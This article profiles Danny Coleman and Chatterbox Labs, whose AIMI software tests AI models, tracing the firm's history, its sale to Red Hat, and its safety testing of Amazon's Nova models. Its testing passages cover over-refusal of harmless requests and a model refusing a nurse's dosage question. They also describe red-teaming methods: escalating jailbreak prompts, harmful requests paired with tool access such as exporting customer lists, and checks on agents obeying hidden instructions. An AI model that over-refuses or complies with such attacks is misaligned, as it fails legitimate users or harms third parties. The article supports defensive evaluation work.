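# Danny Coleman and Chatterbox Labs

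## Danny Coleman and the origins of Chatterbox Labs

Danny Coleman is a British company director who was chief executive of Chatterbox Labs, a small London software firm. The firm's software, AI Model Insights (AIMI), tests other organisations' artificial intelligence (AI) models and reports the risks it finds as numbers. Red Hat, an open-source software company owned by IBM, bought the firm in December 2025. Coleman has argued publicly for independent safety testing of AI models.

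Chatterbox Labs began by analysing what people wrote about brands on Twitter and later moved into AI safety. Two researchers at Queen Mary University of London set it up at the beginning of the 2010s, and Coleman joined its board in 2014.

### Basic concepts

In this field, a model is a program that has learned from examples how to turn an input into an output. Predictive AI outputs a score, a class or a forecast. A bank's credit model, for instance, takes in an applicant's income, debts and payment history and estimates the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. Generative AI produces text, images or other content in response to a prompt, usually an instruction or question typed by a user.

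Predictive AI and Generative AI call for different tests. A bank can compare its credit model's forecasts with what borrowers later did. Red Hat (2025) lists three further qualities that Chatterbox Labs' software examines in Predictive AI: robustness, fairness and explainability. For a credit model, robustness means roughly that a trivial change in the application does not change the decision. Fairness concerns whether some groups of applicants do worse than others without good reason, and explainability concerns whether the bank can work out which facts led to a refusal. A chatbot prompt seldom has a single correct answer, so testers of Generative AI send the model many prompts and judge its responses.

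Much of that judging concerns guardrails, which are controls inside or around a model meant to block harmful requests or outputs. Developers can train a model to decline requests for, say, bomb-making instructions. They can also add a separate filter that checks prompts before they reach the model or replies before they reach the user. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model break its safety rules, for example by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel.

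Guardrails can also cause over-refusal, which is when a model refuses a harmless request. For example, a nurse might ask for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller and get no answer because the question resembles one about poisoning. Suppose a tester sends a model 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones that look similar. If the model answers 10 of the harmful prompts and refuses 40 of the harmless ones, its failure rate on harmful prompts is 5 per cent and its over-refusal rate is 20 per cent. Stricter filtering tends to lower the failure rate and raise the over-refusal rate. A model that refused everything would have a failure rate of zero but be useless, so a buyer learns little from either rate alone.

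Jailbreaks can do more harm when a model can call tools. Tool calling lets the model send instructions to outside software, such as an order to look up a customer in a database. The software carries out the instruction and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, work largely in this way. Jailbreaking an agent can therefore lead to a deleted record or a payment to the wrong person, rather than only text, as with a plain chatbot.

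A model-agnostic testing tool can test any model, whoever built it and however it works. It can do this by examining just the model's inputs and outputs, but the tester then learns only about behaviour that the chosen inputs bring out.

Independent testing means testing by people who did not build the model. It is wanted because developers have an interest in their own products passing. There is disagreement about what else independence requires. Testers who did not build a model may still take fees from the company that did, or sell a remedy for the faults they find.

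### Chatterbox Analytics

Stuart Battersby and Matthew Purver founded the firm as Chatterbox Analytics. Both were members of the Interaction, Media and Communication group in Queen Mary's School of Electronic Engineering and Computer Science. Battersby became chief technology officer and, according to VentureBeat's *Stuart Battersby, Chatterbox Labs*, holds a PhD in cognitive science from Queen Mary. Purver was a lecturer there and later became professor of computational linguistics.

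Sources differ on whether Chatterbox Labs was founded in 2010 or 2011. Queen Mary University of London's *QM entrepreneurs visit Downing Street for high-level technology talks*, which covers an event in January 2012, gives 2010, as does the business directory Craft's *Chatterbox Labs*. Later in 2012, a Queen Mary article about a start-up competition gave 2011. The firm itself gave 2011 in its entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, *Chatterbox Labs*, and Red Hat also uses that year.

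Companies House's *Company Overview for CHATTERBOX LABS LTD (07860307)*, a page of the official UK company register, shows that the company was incorporated on 24 November 2011 as Chatterbox Analytics Ltd and took its present name on 11 October 2013. University spin-outs often exist as projects for some time before anyone registers a company, which probably accounts for both years, though neither of the university's articles mentions the discrepancy.

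The first product helped companies follow conversations about themselves on social media. A client entered keywords, such as a brand name, and the software picked out the relevant messages and worked out who was driving the discussion. Techli's *Chatterbox Analytics Launches Private Beta and Cuts Through Social Network Noise*, an early article based on a telephone interview with Battersby, describes this as finding out who is talking about a brand, who is leading the conversation and who is following. The software also used sentiment detection to sort messages by whether they were positive or negative, so a client could track the balance over time and see whether a conversation was turning for or against it. The intended users were consumer brands, market researchers and public relations agencies. The founders began with Twitter and planned to add Facebook and the Chinese service Weibo.

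Sentiment detection of this kind is Predictive AI in the sense given above, because the system takes in a message and assigns it to a class. Short messages are hard to classify because they contain few words and because slang often reverses a word's ordinary meaning. "Sick", for example, can be a complaint or high praise. Developers usually address this by training the system on a very large number of real messages, so that it learns how people on that network write. They also have to choose training settings, and can often find good ones only by trying many combinations, each of which takes another round of computing.

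In 2011 Intel offered start-ups in east London free use of one of its supercomputers, and Chatterbox was among the first to try it. Battersby told Queen Mary University of London that the firm had used the machine to experiment with different parameters and train its system on millions of tweets. Accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, which Battersby also described as a 33.3 per cent decrease in error rates.

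Both figures describe the same improvement. When accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, the number of messages the system got wrong fell from 150 to 100 in every 1,000, a reduction of one third. The reduction in errors is arguably the more useful figure for a client, who has to deal with the mistakes.

The 90 per cent figure is harder to judge because the university's article does not describe the messages on which the firm measured its accuracy, or specify whether the system had to recognise neutral messages as well as positive and negative ones. Blind guessing gets about half the answers right when there are two classes and about a third when there are three. If 80 per cent of the test messages were positive, a program that always answered "positive" would score 80 per cent. The firm also measured the accuracy of its own product, at a time when it was looking for customers. The figures could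 still be right, and a gain of five points from more data and more tuning is plausible. According to Battersby, the trial also brought the sentiment software to market ahead of schedule.

Through their work with Intel, the founders went to 10 Downing Street on 10 January 2012 for a discussion with the universities and science minister, David Willetts, and Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner. A few months later the firm won a place in Wayra, a start-up programme that the Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica was running in nine countries. Wayra called for applications in March 2012, and more than 1,000 start-ups competed. After a three-day round of pitching, about 30 finalists presented to judges, who chose 16.

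Queen Mary University of London valued the prize at around £40,000, including office space on Tottenham Court Road in central London. Telefónica also gave the winners access to its expertise and tools, and the Chatterbox team presented its product, by then called the Conversation Platform, to some 700 people at the company's sites in Twickenham and Manchester. After six months the start-ups were to pitch again, to Telefónica and other investors, for money in exchange for a stake. Whether Chatterbox raised anything in that second round is unclear, but SiliconANGLE's *Red Hat acquires AI security startup Chatterbox Labs* (2025) puts its total funding from investors since 2011 at under $1 million.

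### Coleman's arrival

Coleman's name does not appear in any of these early accounts. It first appears in the Companies House register, where *People for CHATTERBOX LABS LTD (07860307)* lists everyone who had served as a director before the sale to Red Hat.

| Director | Occupation given | Joined the board | Left the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Daykin | Technology transfer manager | 24 November 2011 | 28 August 2014 |
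| Stuart Battersby | IT | 28 November 2011 | 7 May 2024 |
| Matthew Purver | Lecturer | 28 November 2011 | 28 August 2014 |
| Danny Coleman | Director | 25 February 2014 | Still serving before the sale |

Daykin, whose address on the register was at Queen Mary, joined on the day the company was formed, and the two founders joined four days later. Coleman joined more than two years after them. Six months later, Daykin and Purver left on the same day, and Coleman and Battersby were then the only board members for almost ten years.

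Coleman was the long-serving chief executive of Chatterbox Labs, but the sources that discuss its founding do not identify him as a co-founder. Queen Mary's two articles from 2012 and the Techli piece name only Battersby and Purver as founders. Queen Mary University of London's *Spin out Portfolio*, which describes the firm's later AI business, still lists Purver as the founding academic. Red Hat's 2025 announcement of the purchase called Battersby co-founder and did not mention Coleman. The sources that give Coleman a title, ExecutiveGov's *Deloitte Partners With Chatterbox To Create Ethical AI Technology; Beena Ammanath Quoted* and Craft, call him chief executive.

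On present evidence, Battersby and Purver founded Chatterbox, and Coleman came later to run it. Calling him a co-founder would require some record of him at the firm in 2010 or 2011, and there is no sign of one. Some doubt remains because "founder" is not a legal status in the UK, and a list of directors cannot show who had the idea for a business or worked on it informally in its first months. People also use the word loosely for someone who arrives early and remakes a company.

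It is uncertain exactly when Coleman joined the company. He became a director in February 2014, but he may have started work there earlier or become chief executive later. Battersby's dates as a director and as an employee also differ. He gave up his directorship in May 2024 but was still chief technology officer when Red Hat bought the firm nineteen months later. The company changed its name to Chatterbox Labs four months before Coleman joined the board, and no evidence connects him with the change.

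No reliable biography or early interview seems to cover Coleman's education or his work before 2014. His name is common, so details published about a Danny Coleman may refer to someone else.

His standing within the firm is better documented. Companies House's *Filing history for CHATTERBOX LABS LTD (07860307)* includes entries for both Coleman and Battersby as persons with significant control. UK law uses that term mainly for people who hold more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes, but also for those who control it by other means. The entries do not give the size of either man's stake. Battersby left the board in May 2024, leaving Coleman as the only director.

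## From text analytics to AI model testing

Chatterbox Labs remained a text analysis business for several years after Coleman joined its board. Craft's undated profile, *Chatterbox Labs*, names Coleman as chief executive and describes a firm that sold machine learning and language technology only through partner companies. It specialised in audience segmentation (dividing the public into groups that a marketer can address separately) and "path 2 purchase" technology, which presumably followed the steps that lead someone to buy a product. Partners received the full source code and ran the software on their own premises or in a private cloud.

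Chatterbox Labs later looked beyond marketing. In *Stop Overlooking Unstructured Data*, a blog post apparently from October 2018, the firm argued that most of a large company's data is untidy text scattered around the organisation, such as patient notes, insurance claims or supply chain records in several languages. The business directory Owler, which carried the post, put the firm's staff at 25 or fewer.

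AIMI was public by 26 September 2020, when the online trade publication insideBIGDATA introduced it in *Addressing AI Trust, Systemic Bias & Transparency as Business Priorities*. The item is closer to advertising than to reporting. Battersby had approached the publication, which called him "our friend" and included the firm's product video. The case for AIMI rested on business risk: regulators were fining companies for misusing AI, a biased system could damage a brand, and managers were using systems that nobody in the company understood.

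The change of business therefore became public between October 2018 and September 2020. Work on AIMI probably began earlier, because the firm already described it as patented, and patents often take more than a year to be granted. In October 2025 the firm claimed to have led the way in AI security and safety testing "for over a decade", which would mean it started in 2015 or earlier, when its known products all analysed text. Red Hat credits the team with more than a decade of experience in machine learning systems, which fits the record better.

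It is unclear who first proposed the change. Red Hat's biography of Stuart Battersby credits him with leading AIMI's development and with two AI patents. Coleman's part in the early design is undocumented.

### How AIMI examines a model

AIMI groups its checks under headings that the firm calls pillars. In 2020 there were five: Explain, Trace, Action, Fairness and Vulnerabilities. The firm's later entry in the OECD's catalogue, *Chatterbox Labs*, listed eight: Explain, Actions, Fairness, Robustness, Trace, Testing, Imitation and Privacy. Vulnerabilities was no longer on the list, perhaps because the firm had divided it into more specific headings.

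The OECD entry names the pillars but does not define them. Explain, Fairness and Robustness correspond to the qualities of Predictive AI described earlier. Privacy in this field usually concerns whether an outsider can recover facts about the people in a model's training data by querying the model.

The other names are harder to interpret. Actions may cover what a person would have to change to get a different decision, and Trace may mean following a decision back to the training examples behind it. Researchers use "imitation" to mean copying a model by training a second one on its answers to many questions. Testing is too broad a name to suggest a specific measurement. AIMI's actual measurements may differ from these readings.

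A hypothetical loan decision shows what a test under Explain might involve. A bank refuses applicants if its model estimates more than a 25 per cent chance that they will fail to repay. One applicant earns £28,000, owes £9,000 and has missed two payments, and the model estimates the chance at 31 per cent. A tester resubmits the application several times, changing one fact each time.

| Change to the application | Model's estimate | Decision |
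|---|---|---|
| None | 31 per cent | Refuse |
| Income of £32,000 | 29 per cent | Refuse |
| Debts of £5,000 | 27 per cent | Refuse |
| No missed payments | 18 per cent | Accept |

The missed payments had the largest effect of the three, and removing them would have reversed the decision. The procedure works with any type of model, but its results can depend on how much the test changes each fact. Cutting the debts to zero, for example, might also have reversed the decision. A test that changes one fact at a time can also miss facts that matter only in combination. A buyer would need to know how AIMI handles these choices before relying on its scores, and the firm's public descriptions do not explain it.

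The firm sold a second patented product, AI Data Insights (AIDI), which checks data before anyone designs or builds a model with it. According to the OECD entry, both products work with any model architecture and neither stores the client's data.

### Deloitte and VMware

Chatterbox Labs continued to sell through larger companies. On 15 March 2021, the accounting and consulting company Deloitte announced Model Insights for Trustworthy AI, a product under its own brand that it had built on AIMI (Deloitte, 2021). From April 2021, the product would continuously monitor clients' models for bias and vulnerabilities. Deloitte already had a written framework for trustworthy AI and wanted software to put it into practice. In a Deloitte survey of companies using AI, 95 per cent of respondents had expressed concern about ethical risks.

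The announcement contains one of Coleman's earliest known public statements about AI. He said that, as organisations adopted AI faster, it was "critical to have controls and procedures in place to address ethical concerns". He added that Deloitte's clients would get "deep insights" into how their models were operating, which they could use to reduce ethical risks and confirm that their systems were trustworthy and fair. His remarks were typical of a product launch. They focused on ethics and fairness and did not mention jailbreaks or harmful outputs, which became central to the firm's work once it tested Generative AI.

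The deal gave a very small firm access to Deloitte's clients. Deloitte said that Gartner, a technology research company, had named Chatterbox Labs a "Cool Vendor" in AI governance in 2020. Neither the deal nor the award is evidence that AIMI's measurements were accurate, and the announcement includes no test results. It is unknown how many clients bought the product. Deloitte called the collaboration exclusive but didn't say what the exclusivity covered. Chatterbox Labs was evidently still free to work with technology suppliers, because it was soon adapting AIMI for VMware, whose software lets companies run programs across several cloud services and their own data centres.

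VMware's *TAP Partner Feature* describes two years of joint work to make AIMI run across VMware's systems. The article is undated, but it mentions VMware Private AI, which the company announced in August 2023, and treats the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, as still to come. So the work must have begun in about 2021 or 2022.

In this arrangement AIMI ran as a separate layer over a client's existing models. Staff could use it through a web browser or connect it to other programs. It produced reports for the scientists, for an evaluation group that included lawyers, compliance staff and subject experts, and for the leaders who had to approve a model. According to the article, such a layer was useful because many organisations had written policies on responsible AI but no automated way to check whether their models complied with them.

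### Independence and source code

The firm's main commercial argument was that whoever builds a model should not also evaluate it. The VMware article applies this to software: an organisation should not evaluate AI with the same tools and techniques it used to build it, because "one must not grade their own homework". According to the article, AIMI has no vested interest in how well models perform because it does not build them. This argument mattered to a small supplier because a company that already buys its model-building tools from a large cloud provider may see little need to pay someone else for testing.

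Using a separate tool removes one conflict of interest, but AIMI did not guarantee an independent tester, because it ran on the client's own systems and the client's staff could operate it. The client could therefore decide which models to test and who saw the results. Clients generally wanted to put their models into use, and they were also the firm's source of income.

The firm showed AIMI's source code to clients but not to the public. In the OECD entry, it said it did this because organisations have to be able to explain to a regulator how an algorithm works. The practice may be older than that reason, because the firm also gave partners the source code of its text products. Clients could check how AIMI turned a model's answers into a risk score, but outside researchers could not, which made any score the firm published harder to verify.

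There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret, because a developer who knows the exact prompts in a safety test can train a model to refuse them without making it safer in general. That justifies withholding the prompts, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the code that calculates the scores.

### Generative AI and tool calling

Chatterbox Labs had extended AIMI to generative AI by 2024. In December 2024, it published *Anthropic & Amazon lead the way in AI safety for frontier models*, a comparison of leading models that it had tested "over many months".

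The generative version also runs on the customer's own infrastructure. In *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds*, Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues at Amazon and Chatterbox Labs, including Coleman, explain that this helps developers who cannot easily send an unfinished model to an outside company. AIMI begins with a fixed set of adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw out harmful answers. Every model gets the same set, so a tester can compare the results. AIMI then modifies a prompt step by step until the model gives a harmful answer or the software runs out of variations. Red Hat calls this Progressive Attack Escalation.

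A model might refuse a plain request for a fraudulent email, refuse a reworded version, and comply with the next. A test that stopped after the first refusal would have passed the model. Escalation is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but it makes scores depend heavily on how many variations the software tries. If each variation independently had a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 64 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Real attempts are not independent, so the actual figures would differ, but a failure rate from escalating attacks is not comparable with one from single prompts.

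Chatterbox Labs' *New product release* of 8 October 2025 announced a test for models that call tools. The test examines the model, which the release treats as one of an agent's three main parts. The model determines whether to call a tool and what instructions to send it. The other two parts are the tools, such as databases and payment systems, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects everything.

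AIMI pairs a harmful prompt with the details of a tool the model could use to carry it out. The pairs include prompts to steal data, exploit computer systems and disrupt infrastructure. For example, a tester might tell the model it can use a tool for exporting customer records, then ask it to send the whole customer list to an outside address. AIMI records whether the model rejects the request or starts the tool call. AIMI does not pass the call on to the export tool, so no data leaves the system.

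The firm presented the test mainly as a way to choose a model before building an agent. If the chosen model has weak defences, the team has to write security controls for each tool the agent might call, including tools added later. If the team has results it can compare across several models, it can start with the safest one and replace it when a better one appears.

The announcement gives no results, and the test as the firm describes it has gaps. An attack may not succeed even when the model completes the call, because the scaffolding might block the instruction. A model that rejects a harmful opening request could still go wrong several steps later, after reading a tool's output. The firm also did not mention a matching set of harmless requests, which the test would need to detect over-refusal.

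### The sale to Red Hat

Two months later, on 16 December 2025, Red Hat announced its purchase of Chatterbox Labs. The deal had already closed, and the companies did not disclose its terms, according to CRN's *Red Hat Promises AI Safety Boost Through Chatterbox Labs Acquisition*.

Red Hat said Chatterbox Labs' technology offered AIMI for Generative AI, AIMI for Predictive AI, and guardrails. It said the guardrails find and remedy insecure, toxic or biased prompts before a model goes into use. In a separate Q&A, Red Hat said they monitor a running model's prompts and outputs in real time. The two descriptions could refer to different uses of the same software. Red Hat also mentioned early work on agents, including a way to detect when a model triggers an action through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools.

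Battersby spoke for the firm in the announcement, which does not name Coleman. "We cannot allow safety to become a proprietary black box," he said, presenting the sale as a way to bring the firm's safety measurements to the open source community. Until then AIMI had been proprietary, and only clients had access to its code. Red Hat said it planned to follow its usual practice and make the technology open source "over time", but gave no date.

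The sale also weakened the firm's old argument about independence. Red Hat's parent company, IBM, develops the Granite language models, so AIMI now belongs to a group that builds models as well as testing them. Publishing the code would partly address this problem, because outsiders could check whether the software tests IBM's models the same way as others.

### After the sale

Red Hat does not appear to have published AIMI's code. In a 2026 post about the firm's work with Amazon, Red Hat said that integrating Chatterbox Labs' testing into its products was still to come. On 10 September 2026 Red Hat released version 3.5 of Red Hat AI, its platform for running models. The main safety features in its announcement were EvalHub, which automates evaluations and compliance reports; scores from the testing tool Garak; and NeMo Guardrails, which intercepts malicious tool calls. AIMI was not among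 them. Red Hat may have reused some of AIMI's methods under another name, but it has not publicly identified any.

Battersby's most visible project at Red Hat is asago, short for AI Safety And Governance Orchestration, which Red Hat announced in August 2026. The partners include Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM Research and the Alan Turing Institute. The project addresses the gap between written policy and testing that the VMware article described. Its software is meant to read an organisation's AI policies, identify the risks they cover, generate and run tests for a particular agent, and recommend guardrails or other fixes. It would also record which policy clause each control is based on.

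Asago is openly licensed under Apache 2.0, but it was still in its formation phase when Red Hat announced it. In an accompanying Red Hat blog post, Battersby and a colleague, Alessandro Beltramo, pointed readers to two tools they could already try. One maps policies to risks. The other, midojo, tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in material they read. The October 2025 announcement did not mention this kind of attack. The blog post does not present either tool as part of AIMI.

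In the trade publication IT Brew's article *Red Hat launches 'asago' open-source community*, Battersby said that good safety tools now exist and that the remaining task is to make them usable by businesses without specialist knowledge. Grace Trinidad, an analyst at the research company IDC, thought it was too early to call any of the industry's competing approaches superior, according to the same article.

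Battersby's job title is AI safety and model evaluation architect, and he was still publishing for Red Hat on 27 October 2026, when *AI agent security with policy-driven access control* appeared (Battersby, 2026). Coleman's present role is unknown, though Companies House listed him as the only remaining director before the sale. He may have left when the deal closed, stayed for a handover or taken a job at Red Hat with no public duties. His absence from the purchase announcement is weak evidence for any of these, because a company buying software has an obvious reason to quote the person who led its development.

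## Coleman's case for independent safety testing

In December 2024 Coleman made a statement about AI safety, which Chatterbox Labs published with its comparison of leading models. He found it "very concerning" that safety was still a significant problem despite "all the billions of dollars invested into AI development". It worried him more because AI agents were on the horizon, along with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Speaking "from a societal perspective", he called on "the whole AI industry" to make safety a priority.

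Coleman's argument is strongest as a claim that spending on better models does not by itself make them safe. Developers have to work on safety separately, and Coleman evidently thought they had not done enough. Delay is more dangerous with agents, because a jailbroken agent can carry out a harmful request as well as answer it. There is also a good reason to address the whole industry, though Coleman did not give it. People who want help with an attack can try several models until one complies, so one careful developer can give the public only limited protection. The research nonprofit FAR.AI made this point in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It also concluded that every weakness it had found in current models had a known defence, which supports Coleman's view that the problem is largely one of priorities.

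The argument for independent testing comes from a case study of Amazon's Nova models, in which Dupuy, Coleman and two others say that assessment with AIMI is "unbiased" and makes developers less likely to overlook problems. Two of the four authors work for Amazon, so the wording may not be Coleman's. His own statement does not mention independent testing.

Battersby's remarks in the December 2024 release were more technical. He argued that a tester should examine the whole deployed system, because guardrails both inside and around a model can have weaknesses. The release's unsigned text went further than either man, calling built-in guardrails "brittle and easily evaded".

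### The December 2024 comparison

The firm tested models for eight categories of harm: fraud, hate speech, illegal activity, misinformation, security and malware, self-harm, explicit content and physical violence. Every model except Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's Nova failed all eight. Battersby said that the firm had detected no harmful responses from those two in "some harm categories", which suggests that it detected some in the rest.

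Chatterbox Labs did not explain in the release what counted as a failure. Battersby's remark hints that one harmful response was enough to fail a category. If so, the results depended heavily on how many prompts the firm used, which the release does not state.

Suppose a model answers 1 harmful prompt in 100, and each prompt is an independent trial. With 50 prompts in each category, it has about a 39 per cent chance of failing any one category and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing all eight. With 500 prompts in each, its chance of failing all eight is about 95 per cent. A model that answered half the harmful prompts would also fail all eight.

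The good results have a similar problem. If a tester sends 100 prompts and sees no harmful responses, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. According to the *Amazon Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, Amazon reported that its Nova models responded safely to over 90 per cent of about 2,400 harmful prompts in a private test set, which could mean up to about 240 unsafe responses. Amazon used different prompts, so the figure does not contradict Chatterbox Labs' result, but it shows how much a pass can depend on the choice of test.

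An outsider could not have repeated the comparison from the release, which includes no model versions or prompts. The firm put a fuller table of results on its website, which may have answered some questions about scoring, but repeating the test would still have required AIMI and its private prompts.

A month earlier, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) had taken a more open approach, which let other researchers obtain the same questions and check the work. It tested 24 named model versions on five public benchmarks, including HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests, and XSTest, which tests for over-refusal. The Stanford group also found that prominent models lacked coverage on safety evaluations, which was a good reason for outsiders to test them.

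The firm's broad claim that a persistent tester could get past most models' guardrails in 2024 is easier to accept than its ranking of the models, because the broad claim requires only that the tester found real failures. The ranking also requires that the tester treated every model alike and counted failures sensibly, which readers of the release had to take on trust.

### How newer models perform

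The 2024 ranking is out of date because developers have replaced the models it covered. In July 2026, FAR.AI published a comparison of four newer models. Its researchers built a toolkit that combined known jailbreak techniques, sent the models several hundred thousand prompts, and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak". They defined this as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

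FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its methods would probably cost over $14,000. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 cost less than $300 each. For Grok, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every area tested. FAR.AI warned that these costs assumed an attacker with little skill, and that passing its tests did not certify a model as secure.

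If Chatterbox Labs tested OpenAI's models in 2024, they failed every category. By 2026, OpenAI's model had matched Anthropic's in FAR.AI's comparison. That comparison did not include Amazon's models, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate (the share of attacks that produce a harmful response) in Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), at 7.89 per cent. The study tested attacks spread over several messages. Cisco, which sells AI security products, concluded that repeated attempts remained a risk for every model it tested.

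The newest of these results, on hacking, come from *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026), in which Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli of the data and testing company Scale AI report on 1,849 prompts. The leading open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download, gave a violating response to 44 per cent of them. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16 per cent, and the best two below 1 per cent. The researchers also count over-refusal as a failure, which matters here because most people who ask for security help are defenders.

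Results also vary with the product through which people use a model, as Battersby's argument about testing whole systems would predict. For the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), researchers at McGill University in Canada attacked four consumer chatbots over several messages. Meta AI uses a filter that blocks harmful requests before the model responds, and 5 per cent of attacks on it succeeded, according to a summary from McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. On Gemini's website, 67 per cent succeeded, and the researchers concluded that its consumer layer added essentially no protection.

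Coleman's 2024 complaint therefore still applies to part of the industry. It applies less well to developers whose models now resist most of the attacks in these tests. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment.

### Testing Nova 2 during training

Coleman's two papers with Amazon describe a different use of AIMI, in which the testers examined models that Amazon was still training and reported their findings in time for Amazon to make changes. The first is the case study, and the second is a poster, *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, which Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues wrote after Red Hat bought the firm.

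Neither paper gives a start date for the project. Dupuy and colleagues report that earlier Nova models were first assessed with Chatterbox's software, and that the two teams then worked together while Amazon trained Nova 2. That earlier assessment may have been the December 2024 comparison, which described the first Nova models as brand new. On 30 April 2025, Amazon (2025) listed some of the outside testers of another model, Nova Premier, and Chatterbox Labs was not among them. When Amazon published its technical report on Nova 2, which cites measurements from 26 November 2025, it named Chatterbox Labs among five firms that had assessed the model's guardrails. The Nova 2 work probably began after the favourable result of December 2024, but no published date confirms this.

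Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. Amazon ran AIMI on its own network, so the testers could examine a new checkpoint soon after it became available. A testing team from both companies studied the results and met every two weeks ("bi-weekly" in the poster). It then gave a separate training team a general account of how the model had performed and which kinds of jailbreak had worked.

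Chatterbox Labs kept the test prompts secret, even from the Amazon employees on the testing team. This guarded against overfitting, in which a model learns the test prompts without becoming safer in general. The protection was incomplete because the training team learned which techniques had succeeded and could concentrate on those.

Dupuy and colleagues found that safety did not improve steadily from one version to the next, and that adding safety data did not improve the model's defences proportionately. One reason was that Amazon also had to limit over-refusal and keep the model following instructions. The poster plots the attack success rate on one of Chatterbox's tests against the model's score on SWE-Bench, a test of programming ability. Results were better than at an earlier checkpoint, but an intermediate version, v2, had a slightly lower attack success rate than the version that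 followed. A developer who tested only at the end would not have known that an earlier version was slightly safer.

Averages could also be misleading. The two latest versions of the model had similar average attack success rates but were vulnerable to different techniques. The invented figures below show how this can happen.

| Type of attack | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| First technique | 2 per cent | 16 per cent |
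| Second technique | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Third technique | 18 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Average | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |

A team that looked only at the bottom row would conclude that nothing had changed between the two versions, although an attacker using the first technique would now succeed eight times as often. The case study gives no data for its claim that strength in one area may not carry over to another, and it still contains what looks like an editor's note asking for an example. The poster supports the claim with a chart.

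AIMI also combined techniques, and some combinations worked better than their parts did separately. Ten techniques can be combined into 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, which is more than people could comfortably test by hand on every checkpoint.

The only measurement in the poster's text is the accuracy of the "judge" used to determine whether a response broke the rules. The testers had to update the judge as the models changed, and they kept its accuracy above 95 per cent. Even at that level, errors can distort the results when the model being tested is fairly safe. Suppose a judge is exactly 95 per cent accurate on both harmful and harmless responses, and 20 of a model's 1,000 responses are harmful. The judge will correctly flag 19 of them and wrongly flag 49 harmless ones, so the measured failure rate will be 6.8 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent. If the developer then halves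 the number of harmful responses, the measured rate falls only to 5.9 per cent. The actual judge may have done much better, and its errors may have been mostly of one kind, but small differences between versions need cautious reading.

Amazon's separate tests also showed improvement, though Dupuy and colleagues say that not all of it was due to AIMI. Amazon did not train a version of Nova 2 without the software for comparison, so nobody can say how much difference it made.

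The case study makes a much bolder claim, saying AIMI's escalating attacks "guaranteed" that better test results meant a more robust model in real use. No test of this kind can guarantee that, since attackers may try something the testers did not. Red Hat described the same work more carefully in 2026, calling the results "stronger evidence" of real improvement and noting that the tests covered only jailbreak attempts and refusals, one part of Amazon's safety work. It also reported that testing had found several areas where early versions needed more safeguards, and that targeted improvements followed.

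### Objections to testing by a vendor

Chatterbox Labs sold testing software, so it stood to gain if managers read that almost every model fails a safety test. That is a fair reason to examine its claims closely, but it does not make them false. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, also found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in 2026 for the two weakest models it tested. And Chatterbox Labs praised two developers when it could have failed every one. These points support the firm's general warning about guardrails, but they give little support to the 2024 ranking, which nobody outside the firm could check.

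The firm's secrecy about its methods is a more serious problem. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, argues that trust in AI depends on "shared standards and reproducible results". Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, also stressed the need for repeatable tests and expert evaluators, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

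In 2024, Chatterbox Labs could have published its definition of a successful jailbreak, the versions it tested and how it calculated costs without revealing any prompts. FAR.AI published all three while keeping some of its attacks private. The best argument for withholding the prompts is that publishing them would spoil the test, and Red Hat says it cannot disclose specific attacks for security reasons.

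Critics can also object that a tester who works closely with a developer may become reluctant to criticise it. The Nova 2 tests examined Amazon's own models, and Amazon employed half the papers' authors. The sale to Red Hat added a different tie, since the software now belongs to a group that makes its own models.

The arrangement let the testers examine Nova 2 before its release, which an outsider with no relationship to Amazon could not have done. Problems are usually easier to fix then, and users benefit from the fixes even if they never read a report. Keeping the prompts from Amazon also gave the testers some independence. This may be enough for a developer that wants to improve its model, but a member of the public who wants to know whether the model is safe also needs to know that the testers were free to report bad results.

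Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It is not known how much Amazon paid Chatterbox Labs, if anything, or what share of the firm's income came from Amazon, so outsiders cannot tell whether the firm would have met that standard.

### Publication rights

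On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company equipment and office space and could use internal tools. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

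That power proved important in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

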